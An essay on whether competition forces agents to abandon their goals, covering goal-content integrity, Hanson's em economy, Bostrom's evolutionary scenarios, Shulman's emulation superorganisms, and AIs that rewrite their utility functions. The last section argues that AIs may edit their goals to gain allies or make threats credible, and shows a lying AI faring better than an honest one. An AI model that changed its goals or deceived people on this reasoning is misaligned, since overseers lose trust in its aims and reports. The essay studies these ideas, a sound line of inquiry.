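# Does competition force agents to give up their goals, and would world control prevent it?

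## Why an agent keeps its goals, and how rivals could make it lose them

An agent has goal stability if it keeps its final goals as it learns and modifies itself, and if its successors keep them too. The agent may be a person, firm, state or machine, and a successor is any later version, copy, offspring or delegate that it passes its power to. Philosophers, economists and AI theorists have written about goal stability mostly since the 2000s. Nearly all of their work is theoretical, because nobody has observed an agent that can rewrite its own goals compete with rivals for centuries.

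According to one line of thought in this literature, an agent has good reason to keep its goals, because a future self with other goals would serve the present ones badly. But according to another, agents live among rivals and are subject to selection, the process by which some kinds of agent gain numbers or resources over others because of traits they pass on. If keeping a goal makes an agent lose to its rivals, agents that never had the goal or gave it up may end up controlling the world.

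In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik points out that present-day efforts to shape the values of the far future can have predictable lasting effects only if future agents preserve their goals. Otherwise, those values will mutate into something else within thousands or millions of years. Values have changed a lot in the past. Medieval peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and sexual freedom, and humans value very different things from their fish ancestors. Such change is usually called value drift, which means any change over time in the goals that guide an agent or a civilisation, whatever the cause.

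### The reason to keep a goal

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because of what it leads to. A librarian who wants old books to survive also wants a fire alarm, but would give it up if the books were just as safe without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar instrumental ones. One of these is keeping their present final goals unchanged, which he calls goal-content integrity. In a sense he ranks it above survival, because a software agent that can copy itself exactly need not care much about any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

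The reasoning goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it so that it enjoys burning them. After the change, the agent would be content. But before the change, when the agent must decide whether to let the arsonist near it, it still regards a burnt book as a loss.

Let U be the agent's present goal, expressed as a score for each possible future, and let V be the goal on offer. The agent compares the U-score it expects if it keeps U with the U-score it expects if it adopts V. Suppose U adds a point for each book saved and subtracts one for each book burned, and the agent would save a thousand books if it kept U and burn a thousand if it adopted V. It then compares +1,000 with −1,000. After the change it would rate the burning highly, but that rating is a V-score and doesn't affect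 the choice.

The argument that an agent will keep its goals assumes that the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by the goal it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed this using the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. An agent that scores each future by whatever goal it will have at the time has every reason to adopt a trivially easy goal. An agent that fails to foresee that its actions can alter its goal may alter it by accident. The assumption describes a natural way for an agent to work, but it is doubtful that people always work this way.

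Even agents of the right kind would sometimes change their goals, and Omohundro listed some cases. A goal might refer to itself, as when an agent wants above all to have some other goal. A goal might take up so much memory that the agent does better by trimming it. Or the agent might be dealing with others who can see what it wants, so that a different goal would make its threats believable or win it allies. Bostrom gives a similar list. In each case, the agent drops or amends its present goal because doing so serves that goal. So the argument allows an agent to change its goal, but only if it has a reason to, and rivals can often supply one.

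### What the motive leaves open

An agent that wants to keep its goals may still fail to do so. Tomasik notes that humans already try to preserve their goals with marriage vows, corporate bylaws and mission statements, but societies have drifted anyway, partly because people cannot copy themselves exactly or restore their brains to an earlier state. Minds that run on computers could do both. They could also change far more quickly than brains do, and Tomasik expects goals to drift faster without a vigorous effort to preserve them.

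Internal threats are those that could change an agent's goals even if it were alone in the universe. The agent might learn something wrongly, so that a change in its concept of "book" also changes a goal that depends on that concept. It might make a faulty copy of itself, or think hard about what it wants and come to want something else.

The risk from faulty copying seems to grow with time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, argues that an agent which changes itself a billion times, with an independent chance of going wrong each time, is certain to go wrong. If the error rate is one in a million, the chance that the goal is still intact is about 37% after a million changes and effectively zero after a billion. Yudkowsky's remedy is an agent that proves each change correct before making it. Tomasik doubts that anyone could do this for systems that learn in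 ways nobody can interpret. But the calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent and permanent. An agent that stored its goal in many places and compared the copies could catch many errors, though whether it could catch all of them is an open question.

Reflection differs from the other ways an agent's goals can change, because the agent may welcome the result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Aristotle as an example. On a traditional view, Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone could explain why to him. If he had somehow stopped later generations from abolishing it, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. A change that an agent would endorse after careful thought therefore need not be a defeat for it, and differs from a change that a competitor forces on it.

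External threats come from rivals. In practice, internal and external threats mix. A rival who is catching up may push an agent to improve itself in a hurry, with less checking, and a copying error that ruins the goal then has an external cause. Still, imagining the rivals gone is a workable way to tell the two kinds apart, and the distinction matters a great deal for what a world government could fix.

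### Three ways to lose to a rival

Competition can defeat the motive to keep a goal in three ways.

One is goal editing, an agent's deliberate change of its own final goals. Suppose the book-lover has powerful neighbours who will destroy any agent that cares only about books, but will leave alone an agent that cares equally about books and the neighbours' gardens. The book-lover expects to save no books if it keeps its goal and five hundred if it edits it. Editing therefore serves its present goal better, and a perfectly rational agent would do it. The argument for goal-content integrity still holds, but it now supports editing the goal because the neighbours have changed the options.

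Competition could also lead an agent to hand power to a successor that shares only part of its goal, or none of it. The agent may know that it is too slow or unintelligent to survive against its rivals, and that it could build a faster successor whose goals it cannot fully check. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent has a 10% chance of surviving as it is, while its successor would have a 60% chance but would put only half of its effort into the original goal. By the agent's own standards, keeping power is then worth 0.1 and handing it over is worth 0.3. A founder makes a similar choice when bringing in a tougher manager to save the firm. With no rivals, the agent could wait until it had checked the successor properly, but competition may not leave it enough time.

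Then there is loss of share, which needs no decision at all. Here the agent's goal stays exactly as it was, and what falls is the fraction of total resources held by agents that have the goal. The arithmetic is worth doing, because small differences in growth look harmless. Take two agents that start with one unit of wealth each. One grows at 5% a year and the other at 4%, perhaps because it spends about a hundredth of its wealth each year on the thing it cares about. After t years the slower agent's share of the total is

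1 / (1 + (1.05/1.04)^t).

After 100 years the slower agent has about 50 units and the faster one about 131, so the slower agent's share has fallen from half to about 28%. Its share is 13% after 200 years and 0.8% after 500, although by then it owns more than 300 million times what it started with. Even if it had started with 99% of everything, its share would fall to half in about 480 years.

Whether that agent has lost depends on what it wants. If it wants a library of a certain size, it got one centuries ago, and the rival's wealth makes no difference to it. If it wants as many books as possible, it is still doing very well in absolute terms, as long as there is something left to grow into. Its share of the total matters when resources run out, when the fast agent decides to take the slow one's holdings by force, or when the two disagree about how the world should be and the bigger side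 gets its way. The example also assumes that the slow agent stays slow for 500 years and never copies what its rival does.

Tomasik distinguishes drift in the goals of individuals from a shift in the distribution of goals. After a thousand years, a world where every book-lover became an arsonist may look the same as one where arsonists multiplied faster than book-lovers. *The future of values*, an essay on how people might come to choose their children's values, gives an example of the second kind of change: even if parents could make their children's values match their own perfectly, humanity's values would still shift because some parents would have more children than others. It adds that this selection could be somewhat stronger than it is today.

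Tomasik finds drift in individuals' goals more troubling for planning than competition between fixed goals. If goals are fixed, a goal's expected control over the future is roughly proportional to the resources behind it today, so it makes sense to gather resources for a goal one cares about. If the goals themselves mutate, power gathered now may end up serving something unrecognisable. The rule of proportion holds only when nobody can tell which goals will slow their holders' growth. Someone who knew that loving books lowers annual growth by one percentage point would expect book lovers to control much less of the future than their present share suggests.

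### Hanson on value drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, brought these processes together in a February 2018 blog post, "On Value Drift". He observes that what happens in any region of space and time depends on the preferences of the actors who can influence it, how much power each of them has, and the constraints the universe imposes. Outcomes can therefore move away from what someone wants even if nobody's preferences change, because power can shift between actors. Hanson thinks values have also drifted throughout history, in something like a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far they can go.

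He names several causes of value change. Internal drift is change in a creature's values over its own lifetime. Culture drift is change that many creatures undergo together. Influence drift is random change in who has power, as when one family happens to get rich and another goes broke. Competition makes some values more common because those who hold them consistently win important contests. Inertia works against all of these causes, since values tied to entrenched institutions change more slowly.

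From this list, Hanson argues that it may be possible to build competitive AIs with protected values, meaning that the parts encoding the values are small, stored in several places and sealed off from changes elsewhere in the system. Such AIs might suffer much less internal and cultural drift than humans do, but values would still drift across a population of them through influence drift and competition. This seems right as far as it goes, since protecting an agent's goal from its own mistakes doesn't stop a rival from growing faster.

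Influence drift, unlike competition, does not favour some goals over others. If power changes hands purely by luck, an agent's expected share tomorrow is its share today. Luck can still wipe a goal out, since a goal with no holders left does not come back. In the simplest models of random drift in biology, a variant that makes up a tenth of the population has a one in ten chance of eventually taking over and a nine in ten chance of vanishing. Under competition, a goal's expected share falls if having that goal makes an agent worse at winning. Hanson's list does not settle which goals have this effect, and much of the disagreement in the later literature is about that question.

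The most pessimistic answer is that nearly every goal worth having puts an agent at a disadvantage. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes this fear for AIs that can copy themselves very quickly. They might multiply until each has barely enough resources to run, and under that pressure they would ignore their original values and become identical maximisers of power and reproduction. Millidge then asks whether such competition really destroys all values. The fear assumes that caring about anything besides power and reproduction is always a disadvantage, and that the disadvantage is always large enough to matter.

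Carlsmith doubts Hanson's reading of history. He takes Hanson to hold that human values changed mainly through competition, contingency, and economic and technological change, with rational reflection playing little part. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by the present day if they had the chance to think it over. If reflection played a larger part than Hanson allows, Aristotle might have welcomed some of the changes in values since his time. It is hard to see how anyone would measure how much reflection contributed.

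Hanson is fairly calm about the drift. He writes that people may someday coordinate to stop it, but he doubts that they are close to doing so, and for now he counts it among the "possibly lamentable facts of life that we cannot change". The Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* gives some of his reasons in its notes of a later talk. Decision theory treats values as fixed, so the thought of them changing is frightening. But people keep the peace through norms and laws, and have never done so by all wanting the same things. He thinks norms and laws are probably a more robust way to coordinate in the long run than trying to stop values from changing. That is a good answer for someone who mainly wants peace, but it is less comforting to someone who wants the books to survive.

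### Removing the rivals

If rivals are the problem, the obvious solution is to have none. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which there are several independent powers and none can dictate to the rest.

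A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nothing else can thwart. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself, provided that it coordinates behaviour tightly enough. A singleton can contain many different agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. But a government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach, because it would still have rivals.

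Bostrom hopes that a singleton, a single power in control of the world, could change which traits selection rewards. But his definition requires only that a singleton be able to protect its existence and supremacy, not its goals. A world government could stay supreme for a million years while its goals changed completely, through copying errors or a slow shift in the balance among the agents inside it.

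Any case in which agents with different goals compete therefore raises two questions. The first is whether competition makes the agents lose their goals and, if so, whether this happens by editing, succession or loss of share. The second is whether the pressure would stop if one power ruled all of them.

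## An economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson worked out one such case long before he wrote about value drift. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they learn to write an artificial intelligence from scratch. They would need a good model of the brain's small parts, such as cells and synapses, and a scan of how those parts connect in one particular person. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. He called the result an upload, and later, in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), an emulation, or "em".

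Nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive before AI was halfway to human ability, and that now looks wrong. But the economic argument requires only minds that are useful at work and cheap to copy.

### Why wages fall

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a second copy of her. The copy would start with all her training, but it would own nothing and would have to support itself. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected its wages to cover the minimum standard of living that would make its life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware and repay it. So she keeps making copies, each of which lowers wages a little, until wages fall to the lowest she would accept.

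Other lawyers may find this appalling and refuse to copy themselves, but that doesn't protect their wages. Suppose a lawyer's hardware costs 10 a day to run and lawyers earn 200 a day. Of a thousand uploaded lawyers, 999 would not make a copy that earned less than 100, but one is content for her copies to earn 12. She makes copies until most contract lawyers are copies of her and the wage is close to 12. The other 999 can work for that wage or stop working.

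In *The Age of Em*, Hanson sets the wage floor slightly higher. He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once employers can choose among scans of about 1,000 people and about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink towards subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib in 2016, called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but agreed that it would fit an economy where people can copy minds like software.

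Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explains why Malthus's prediction has failed so far but might still come true. Most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and human reproduction is slow. Neither limit applies to uploads, because they are files that can be copied, and Bostrom thinks their population could double in days.

Suppose the number of uploads doubles every week and output doubles every month. After 30 days there are 2^(30/7), or about 19.5, times as many uploads sharing twice the output, so income per head has fallen to 2/19.5, about a tenth of what it was. It keeps halving roughly every nine days, so uploads whose income began at a hundred times the cost of their hardware would earn only enough to cover that cost after about two months. Factories probably could not build computers that fast, and Hanson estimates that the em economy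 would double every few weeks. But as long as the population can grow faster than output, faster economic growth only delays the fall in income.

Ems at this wage are poor mainly in that they have little free time. Hanson points out that they need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or dirt, and they spend the free time they do have in beautiful virtual worlds.

### Who gets copied

So far, the rivals have lost share, but nobody's goals have changed. The lawyer was always content with 12 a day, and her rivals still want what they wanted before. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the dominant values among uploads would soon be those of the few originals with the most extreme values, who were willing to work for the least.

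According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, Hanson expects the whole em economy to be copied from a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand. All the copies of one person would form a clan, which might have billions or even trillions of members. Hanson expects successful ems to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, married and religious, and to work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Most em work would be done by copies that start in the morning and end or retire when the day's work is done. The 1994 essay predicts that selection would favour people who see the end of such a copy as not much worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk.

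Caplan thinks Hanson should have gone further. In another post for Econlib (2016), he notes that Hanson often predicts what ems will do from what humans typically do, yet says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. Caplan suggests that employers would pick the most "robot-like" people they can find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, most of the book's detail about em society would be roughly the opposite of the truth. The objection seems fair, and if Caplan is right, the threat to ordinary human goals is worse than Hanson's account suggests.

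Goals could also change within individuals. Hanson expects that after the first selection, further change will depend on how far people's values drift with age or bend under extreme circumstances. Lenders could speed this up, because they want their money back and would look for capable people whose values are extreme and pliable. Someone might also alter minds with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, starting again from the same saved copy until it worked. Hanson does not recommend this, and suspects ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

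He expects that, over many rounds of copying, selection will favour whatever values bring a lineage the greatest long-term return on its investments. People who are reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, as would eventually those who copy themselves wildly for the company and run down their wealth. Leisure would survive only as far as it makes for better workers, and "frills" that don't earn back their cost would disappear.

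### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom starts from the same technology but describes worse outcomes. In his first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, neuroscientists learn to separate a mind into modules and to connect modules from different people. An upload then has little reason to keep its own arithmetic module when it can rent a better one by the minute. The same goes for language, and then for decisions about its own life, which it can leave to a certified module that reads its goals and manages its assets. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The result may be a rich and intricate economy in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom sees no moral difference between minds that run on neurons and minds that run on silicon, but he thinks this world would be worthless because there would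 be "nobody there to benefit from it".

In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious, but almost everything that makes life worth living is gone. People enjoy jokes, love, games, music and friendship for their own sake because these activities helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom sees no guarantee that these activities will keep helping. The fittest way of life in an upload economy may be nonstop, repetitive drudgery.

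Whether the first scenario could happen depends largely on whether minds can be split into parts that work separately. Hanson assumes they mostly can't. In *The Age of Em*, brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. He expects ems to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting, but probably not to lose any large human capacity. Bostrom grants that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient. For example, a mathematics module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside. But he sees no compelling reason to count on this, because the human design may be best only for minds made of neurons.

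The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end when people learned enough to merge minds or split off parts of them, and that what would follow was hard to predict. The outsourcing Bostrom describes begins at about that point. Recognisably human ems could dominate for a while and then lose to something else.

Bostrom takes seriously the hope that play and art could survive as a form of advertising, but he doubts it. Peacocks grow huge tails because only a healthy peacock can support one, and people may write songs for a similar reason. But many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. An employer who wants to know whether an upload is clever could pay an auditor to inspect its mind, which is cheaper than commissioning a symphony. Even if some displays survived, they might not be worth having. At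 potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of their own wealth.

Bostrom calls agents that keep both their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic agents", and he distinguishes two ways others might outcompete them. They might gradually lose their resources and die out, as species do. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He regards even the milder outcome as a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. That follows if the goal is to have as much good life as possible, but not if a fixed amount is enough, as with the book-lover's library.

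### Giving up before the defeat

Selection normally takes time, but Bostrom describes how its effects could arrive early. A region that taxed outsourcing and spent the money on its poets would grow more slowly than a neighbouring region that did neither, and the neighbour would eventually overtake it. With uploads, this may not take long. If the region's people foresee it, they may cut the spending on poets before any rival has harmed them. Bostrom calls this an anticipatory effect, and it is one of his reasons for thinking that only a singleton could control evolution.

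An agent can cut back on an activity and still value it. A region that suspends its festivals for ten years to survive, and intends to bring them back, still has its goal. But if the pressure never lets up, the festivals never come back, and an outside observer couldn't tell this region from one that had stopped caring about them. Bostrom mentions both possibilities when discussing a war over resources, in which some eudaemonic agents might survive only by losing their inclinations or by suppressing them for ever.

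The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that is certain to lose whatever it does. That agent has no reason to give anything up, and would do better to spend its remaining money on festivals. Foresight makes an agent drop its costly aims only if doing so would save it, and only if it values survival for its own sake or expects the sacrifice to bring it something later. Agents in a close race are in that position, but not agents that are hopelessly behind, or those so far ahead that they can survive while still paying for their poets.

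### Copies that die for a shared goal

Hanson's ems are mostly separate workers who trade with one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would instead favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, much as worker ants are.

Human workers get tired, bored and distracted. A superorganism could save an emulation's state when it is working best, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, then delete the copy and reuse the hardware for a new one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. The superorganism could also test different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from those that did best, and delete the rest. Its members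 would consent to this treatment, which emulations who care about their own survival would try to escape.

When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computers, and the others can then no longer pay for the hardware they run on. Shulman also gives the example of two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but would lose 90% of their own population to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for a society of individuals, but for a superorganism it would be much like the deletion and replacement that happen every day. A superorganism can therefore threaten such an attack when a society of individuals can't.

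Some people might agree to live like this. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Someone who thinks that way may not much mind deletion if a nearly identical copy carries on. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for a country. Only a few willing people would be needed, since the whole group could descend from one of them.

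In this case, competition favors keeping goals stable. Copies that live different lives might come to want different things and start to quarrel. A superorganism prevents this by deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from the same saved state, so billions of workers can share exactly the same motives for as long as that state is kept. This stability gives the group a competitive advantage. But the goals preserved are those of whichever lineage won, and most of the goals that people hold today would not be among them.

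The winner's goal is not entirely safe either. Shulman expects superorganisms in close competition to experiment recklessly with their own software. If a change raises productivity but risks causing insanity or altering values, rivals who adopt it may force everyone else to follow. Saved copies are a good defence against accidents, but a group that restored its earlier self to undo such a change would also lose the productivity it needs to compete.

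Hanson disagrees in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that successful systems in nature and human society tend to share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones, as a team has more of a common purpose than a nation. He also argues that constantly returning to one saved mind would slow innovation, because copies learn different things in different jobs and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains more cheaply. For example, an em could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer cover its costs, and keeping that agreement wouldn't require loyalty to its clan.

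Hanson seems right that most tasks don't require a common purpose. His objection about innovation is strong for work that takes months to learn, but weaker for short tasks, where a copy learns little worth keeping. Contracts are also a weak answer to the example of war, because no court can restrain the two powers involved. Even Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained em would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. So the disagreement is mostly about whether groups of copies would stay the size of a large firm or grow to the size of a state.

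### From low wages to changed goals

Low wages do not by themselves change what anyone wants. Most humans before the industrial era lived near subsistence, as Hanson points out, and they still had songs, religions and families. Poverty removes a goal only if pursuing it takes resources that its holders can't spare, and if rivals without the goal can take their place.

People who own capital seem to have a way out, because they don't live on wages. Hanson insists that although the value of human labour collapses, total wealth grows enormously, and anyone with a broad portfolio of shares and property gets richer while doing nothing. He compares humans in the em era to today's retirees, who are rarely killed or robbed.

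Suppose that wealth fully reinvested in the em economy doubles every month, and that a human owner spends 5% of her wealth each month on things she cares about. Her wealth then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a month. Hanson suggests that the em era might last only a year or two by the calendar. After two years she is almost five million times richer than when she started, while an investor who spent nothing is nearly 17 million times richer. She has kept her goals and avoided poverty, but her share of the world's wealth has fallen to about 29% of what it was. Hanson makes the same point when he tells readers who don't want to be copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

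Bostrom doubts that even this much is secure. Owners keep their wealth only if somebody enforces their property rights, and a powerful majority that has no use for them might rob them openly or get the law changed in its own favour. Hanson's 1994 essay had already argued that theft on this scale is rare between groups that live and trade together. In his example, short people could murder all the tall people tonight, but they would then have to wonder who would be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He therefore advises against segregating uploads or treating them as property. The analogy is reassuring only as long as the groups need each other, and humans in the em economy mostly collect dividends rather than do useful work.

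Bostrom has two further worries about leaving the matter to owners. The first is that their values, or their children's, may change over the ages. The second is that the continued existence of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A million people might all want such agents to exist in the far future, but each might decide that a single contribution would make no difference and spend the money on something else.

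Bostrom thinks new kinds of agent would appear even if uploads checked every copy against the original before running it. He accepts that technology could reduce copying errors to almost nothing, which would remove one source of the variation that selection needs. But uploads would still learn and mature after they were copied, pick up ideas from one another, and install new abilities whose combined effects nobody can fully predict. If they shared modules, a new combination might behave in ways that none of its parts did. A society could prevent all this only by banning experiment, enhancement and social change, and he finds such a fossilised world undesirable in itself.

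He suggests a partial remedy he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, an upload gives someone it trusts, perhaps an unchanged copy of itself, the authority to reverse the change if the upload would not have approved of the result beforehand. That could catch a lot of accidental drift, but it has the same problem as Shulman's saved states when the change also makes the upload more competitive.

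Bostrom's other reply, that selection can work on differences that already exist, is harder to answer. Some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make as many copies as possible and happily give up leisure to make more. If one original in a thousand is like this, and her copies double weekly while everyone else's double monthly, hers make up half the population after about three months. This happens without any copying errors, and exact copying even helps her, because all her descendants are as keen to copy themselves as she is. Hanson similarly points out that a copy starts with all of its parent's values, whereas human children pick up many of theirs from people other than their parents.

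### Whether changed descendants are a loss

Hanson and Bostrom agree on much of this but react to it very differently. Hanson gives moral progress little credit for past changes in values, and he expects descendants to differ from today's people mainly because they will live in different conditions. He compares his readers to parents whose children have turned out strange. In his view, parents may disown a child whose values they can't stand, but they should first try hard to see things as the child does. He argues that the em world looks rather good from the ems' point of view, since huge numbers of them find their lives worth living and productive people tend to be happy.

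Bostrom (2014) agrees that outsiders are poor judges of how an em would feel. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, he warns readers against projecting their own feelings onto a worker who never stops. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to the same book, lists some of his considerations on both sides. Employers might select people who love their work, and ems would be free of injury and some other things that make people miserable today. On the other hand, it isn't obvious that happiness makes anyone work harder, and if it doesn't, selection wouldn't favor it.

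Hanson extends his argument well past the em era in *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 blog post. He predicts that with enough further evolution, descendants will simply and knowingly value having more descendants, and calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. A later post, *More On Evolved Values*, softens the prediction a little. Because the conscious mind works partly as a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression, descendants might want reproduction above all else, including today's goals, without admitting it even to themselves.

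He accepts the prospect because he thinks the alternative is worse. He sees no escape except to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. He expects such a civilisation to rot, clinging to its old values while losing influence, until it met aliens who had gone on competing.

More recently, Hanson (2025) has used the argument against people who fear AI. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training an AI reveals little about what it will want once it is powerful, and that it will probably want things with no value in them. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would apply to all human descendants, since selection and culture will change them too.

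That is a good challenge to anyone who fears changed machines but not changed humans. It doesn't trouble someone who fears both, and Bostrom's 2004 paper is about what might become of humanity's own descendants. He rejects the idea that the winners of an evolutionary contest deserve to win. A plague that killed every mammal on Earth would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that wouldn't make the result good. He says there is no strong reason to assume that his scenarios will or won't happen by default, and he thinks that is bad enough when everything of value could be lost.

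Much of the dispute therefore depends on what selection would remove. If ems lose their taste for music and gain one for contract law, Hanson's advice to look at their world from the inside is reasonable, and a reader who follows it may find that the loss is mostly a matter of taste. The advice doesn't work for the world of the mindless outsourcers, because no one there experiences anything. Hanson's ems are conscious if the people scanned are conscious and a faithful copy of a brain feels what the brain felt, but nothing in his economics requires whatever replaces them to feel anything.

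## An AI that rewrites its goals to win allies

In Hanson's economy, goals change mainly because some people make more copies of themselves than others. An AI that can rewrite its own goals can adapt to its rivals more quickly, by changing what it wants so that they will treat it better, as the book-lover does when it learns to care about its neighbours' gardens.

In Omohundro's example, an agent makes its threats believable by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would do it more harm than good, and letting possible attackers see that desire. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes agents that have less choice about changing their goals. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to care about a marketer's products. A system that has lost a war would rather let the victor rewrite some of its goals than be destroyed, and a criminal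 system might agree to value the law to stay out of prison.

Bostrom gives two social reasons an agent might change its goals. First, others may use its goals to predict how it will behave, so an agent that needs partners might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let them verify that it has. Second, others may simply care what the agent wants, which gives it a reason to change its goals to please them or, if it is hostile, to frustrate them. People sometimes do something similar, and Bostrom's example is a person who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love that child for its own sake.

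Omohundro and Bostrom treated these cases as exceptions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that such cases would be common for any AI that operates among other agents powerful enough to affect it. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a machine that can handle roughly any intellectual task, and a utility function is a goal written as a score, like the book-lover's U.

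### When an edit pays

Miller and colleagues give three conditions for goal editing. The AI must expect that changing its goal would serve the original goal better than keeping it. It must care how other agents will act towards it. And those agents must be able to observe its goal, at least partly.

Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker have 100 units of metal between them, and each unit is enough for one paperclip or one thumbtack. A war would destroy 20 units and give each AI an even chance of winning the other 80, so each would get 40 on average. If they split the metal peacefully, each would get 50.

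Promising to keep the peace would not stop them from fighting if an AI could capture 95 units, and leave the other with nothing, by attacking while the other keeps its promise. Attacking is then better whatever the other does. It brings 95 units instead of 50 if the other keeps its promise, and 40 instead of nothing if the other attacks. Each knows this about the other, so neither can rely on the other's promise, and they fight.

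Now suppose both AIs rewrite their goals to give half a point for each paperclip or thumbtack, and each can verify the other's new code. Fifty paperclips and fifty thumbtacks are then worth 50 points to each AI. A surprise attack would leave only 95 units of metal, enough for at most 47.5 points, so neither AI wants to attack any more. The change also serves their original goals better, since each AI gets 50 of the object it originally valued instead of an expected 40.

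Even if peace makes more paperclips, the paperclip maker can't secure it just by behaving peacefully while still wanting only paperclips. The thumbtack maker has to decide now whether to trust it later, when betrayal would bring 95 units, so it responds to the goal itself. Bostrom points out, about a different reason for editing goals, that an agent could get an equivalent result by acting at every moment as if it had the new goal. That works when others respond only to what the agent does.

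A merger like this moves goals around without destroying them. The paperclip maker gives up half its concern for paperclips, and the thumbtack maker takes up the same amount. But if thumbtacks need slightly more metal than paperclips, an AI that counts both equally will make only paperclips. The thumbtack maker should insist on a different merged goal, such as one that counts only the smaller pile.

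The best merged goal may not be an ordinary utility function. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) noticed that two AIs might refuse to merge into an agent that is rational by the standards of decision theory, yet agree to merge into one that isn't. If a prize can't be divided, for example, both AIs might accept a fair coin toss for it. But an agent that maximises a weighted total of their utilities never strictly prefers tossing a coin to putting the prize to whichever use scores higher, so the two might want a merged agent that tosses the coin anyway.

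Changing its goals need not make an AI nicer, either. Miller and colleagues point out that if two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly hates getting less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents are like this, they get nothing. An AI might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody bothers to blackmail it. In another example, a paperclip-making AI that expects enemies makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips.

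Even making itself honest can leave an AI worse off. Suppose an AI holds a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the fields if they can't tell. An AI that cannot lie will announce a strong castle, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 1 when the fields are raided, an honest AI loses 5 on average. An AI known to lie loses only 1, because attackers ignore what it says and raid the fields.

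### How far the editing goes

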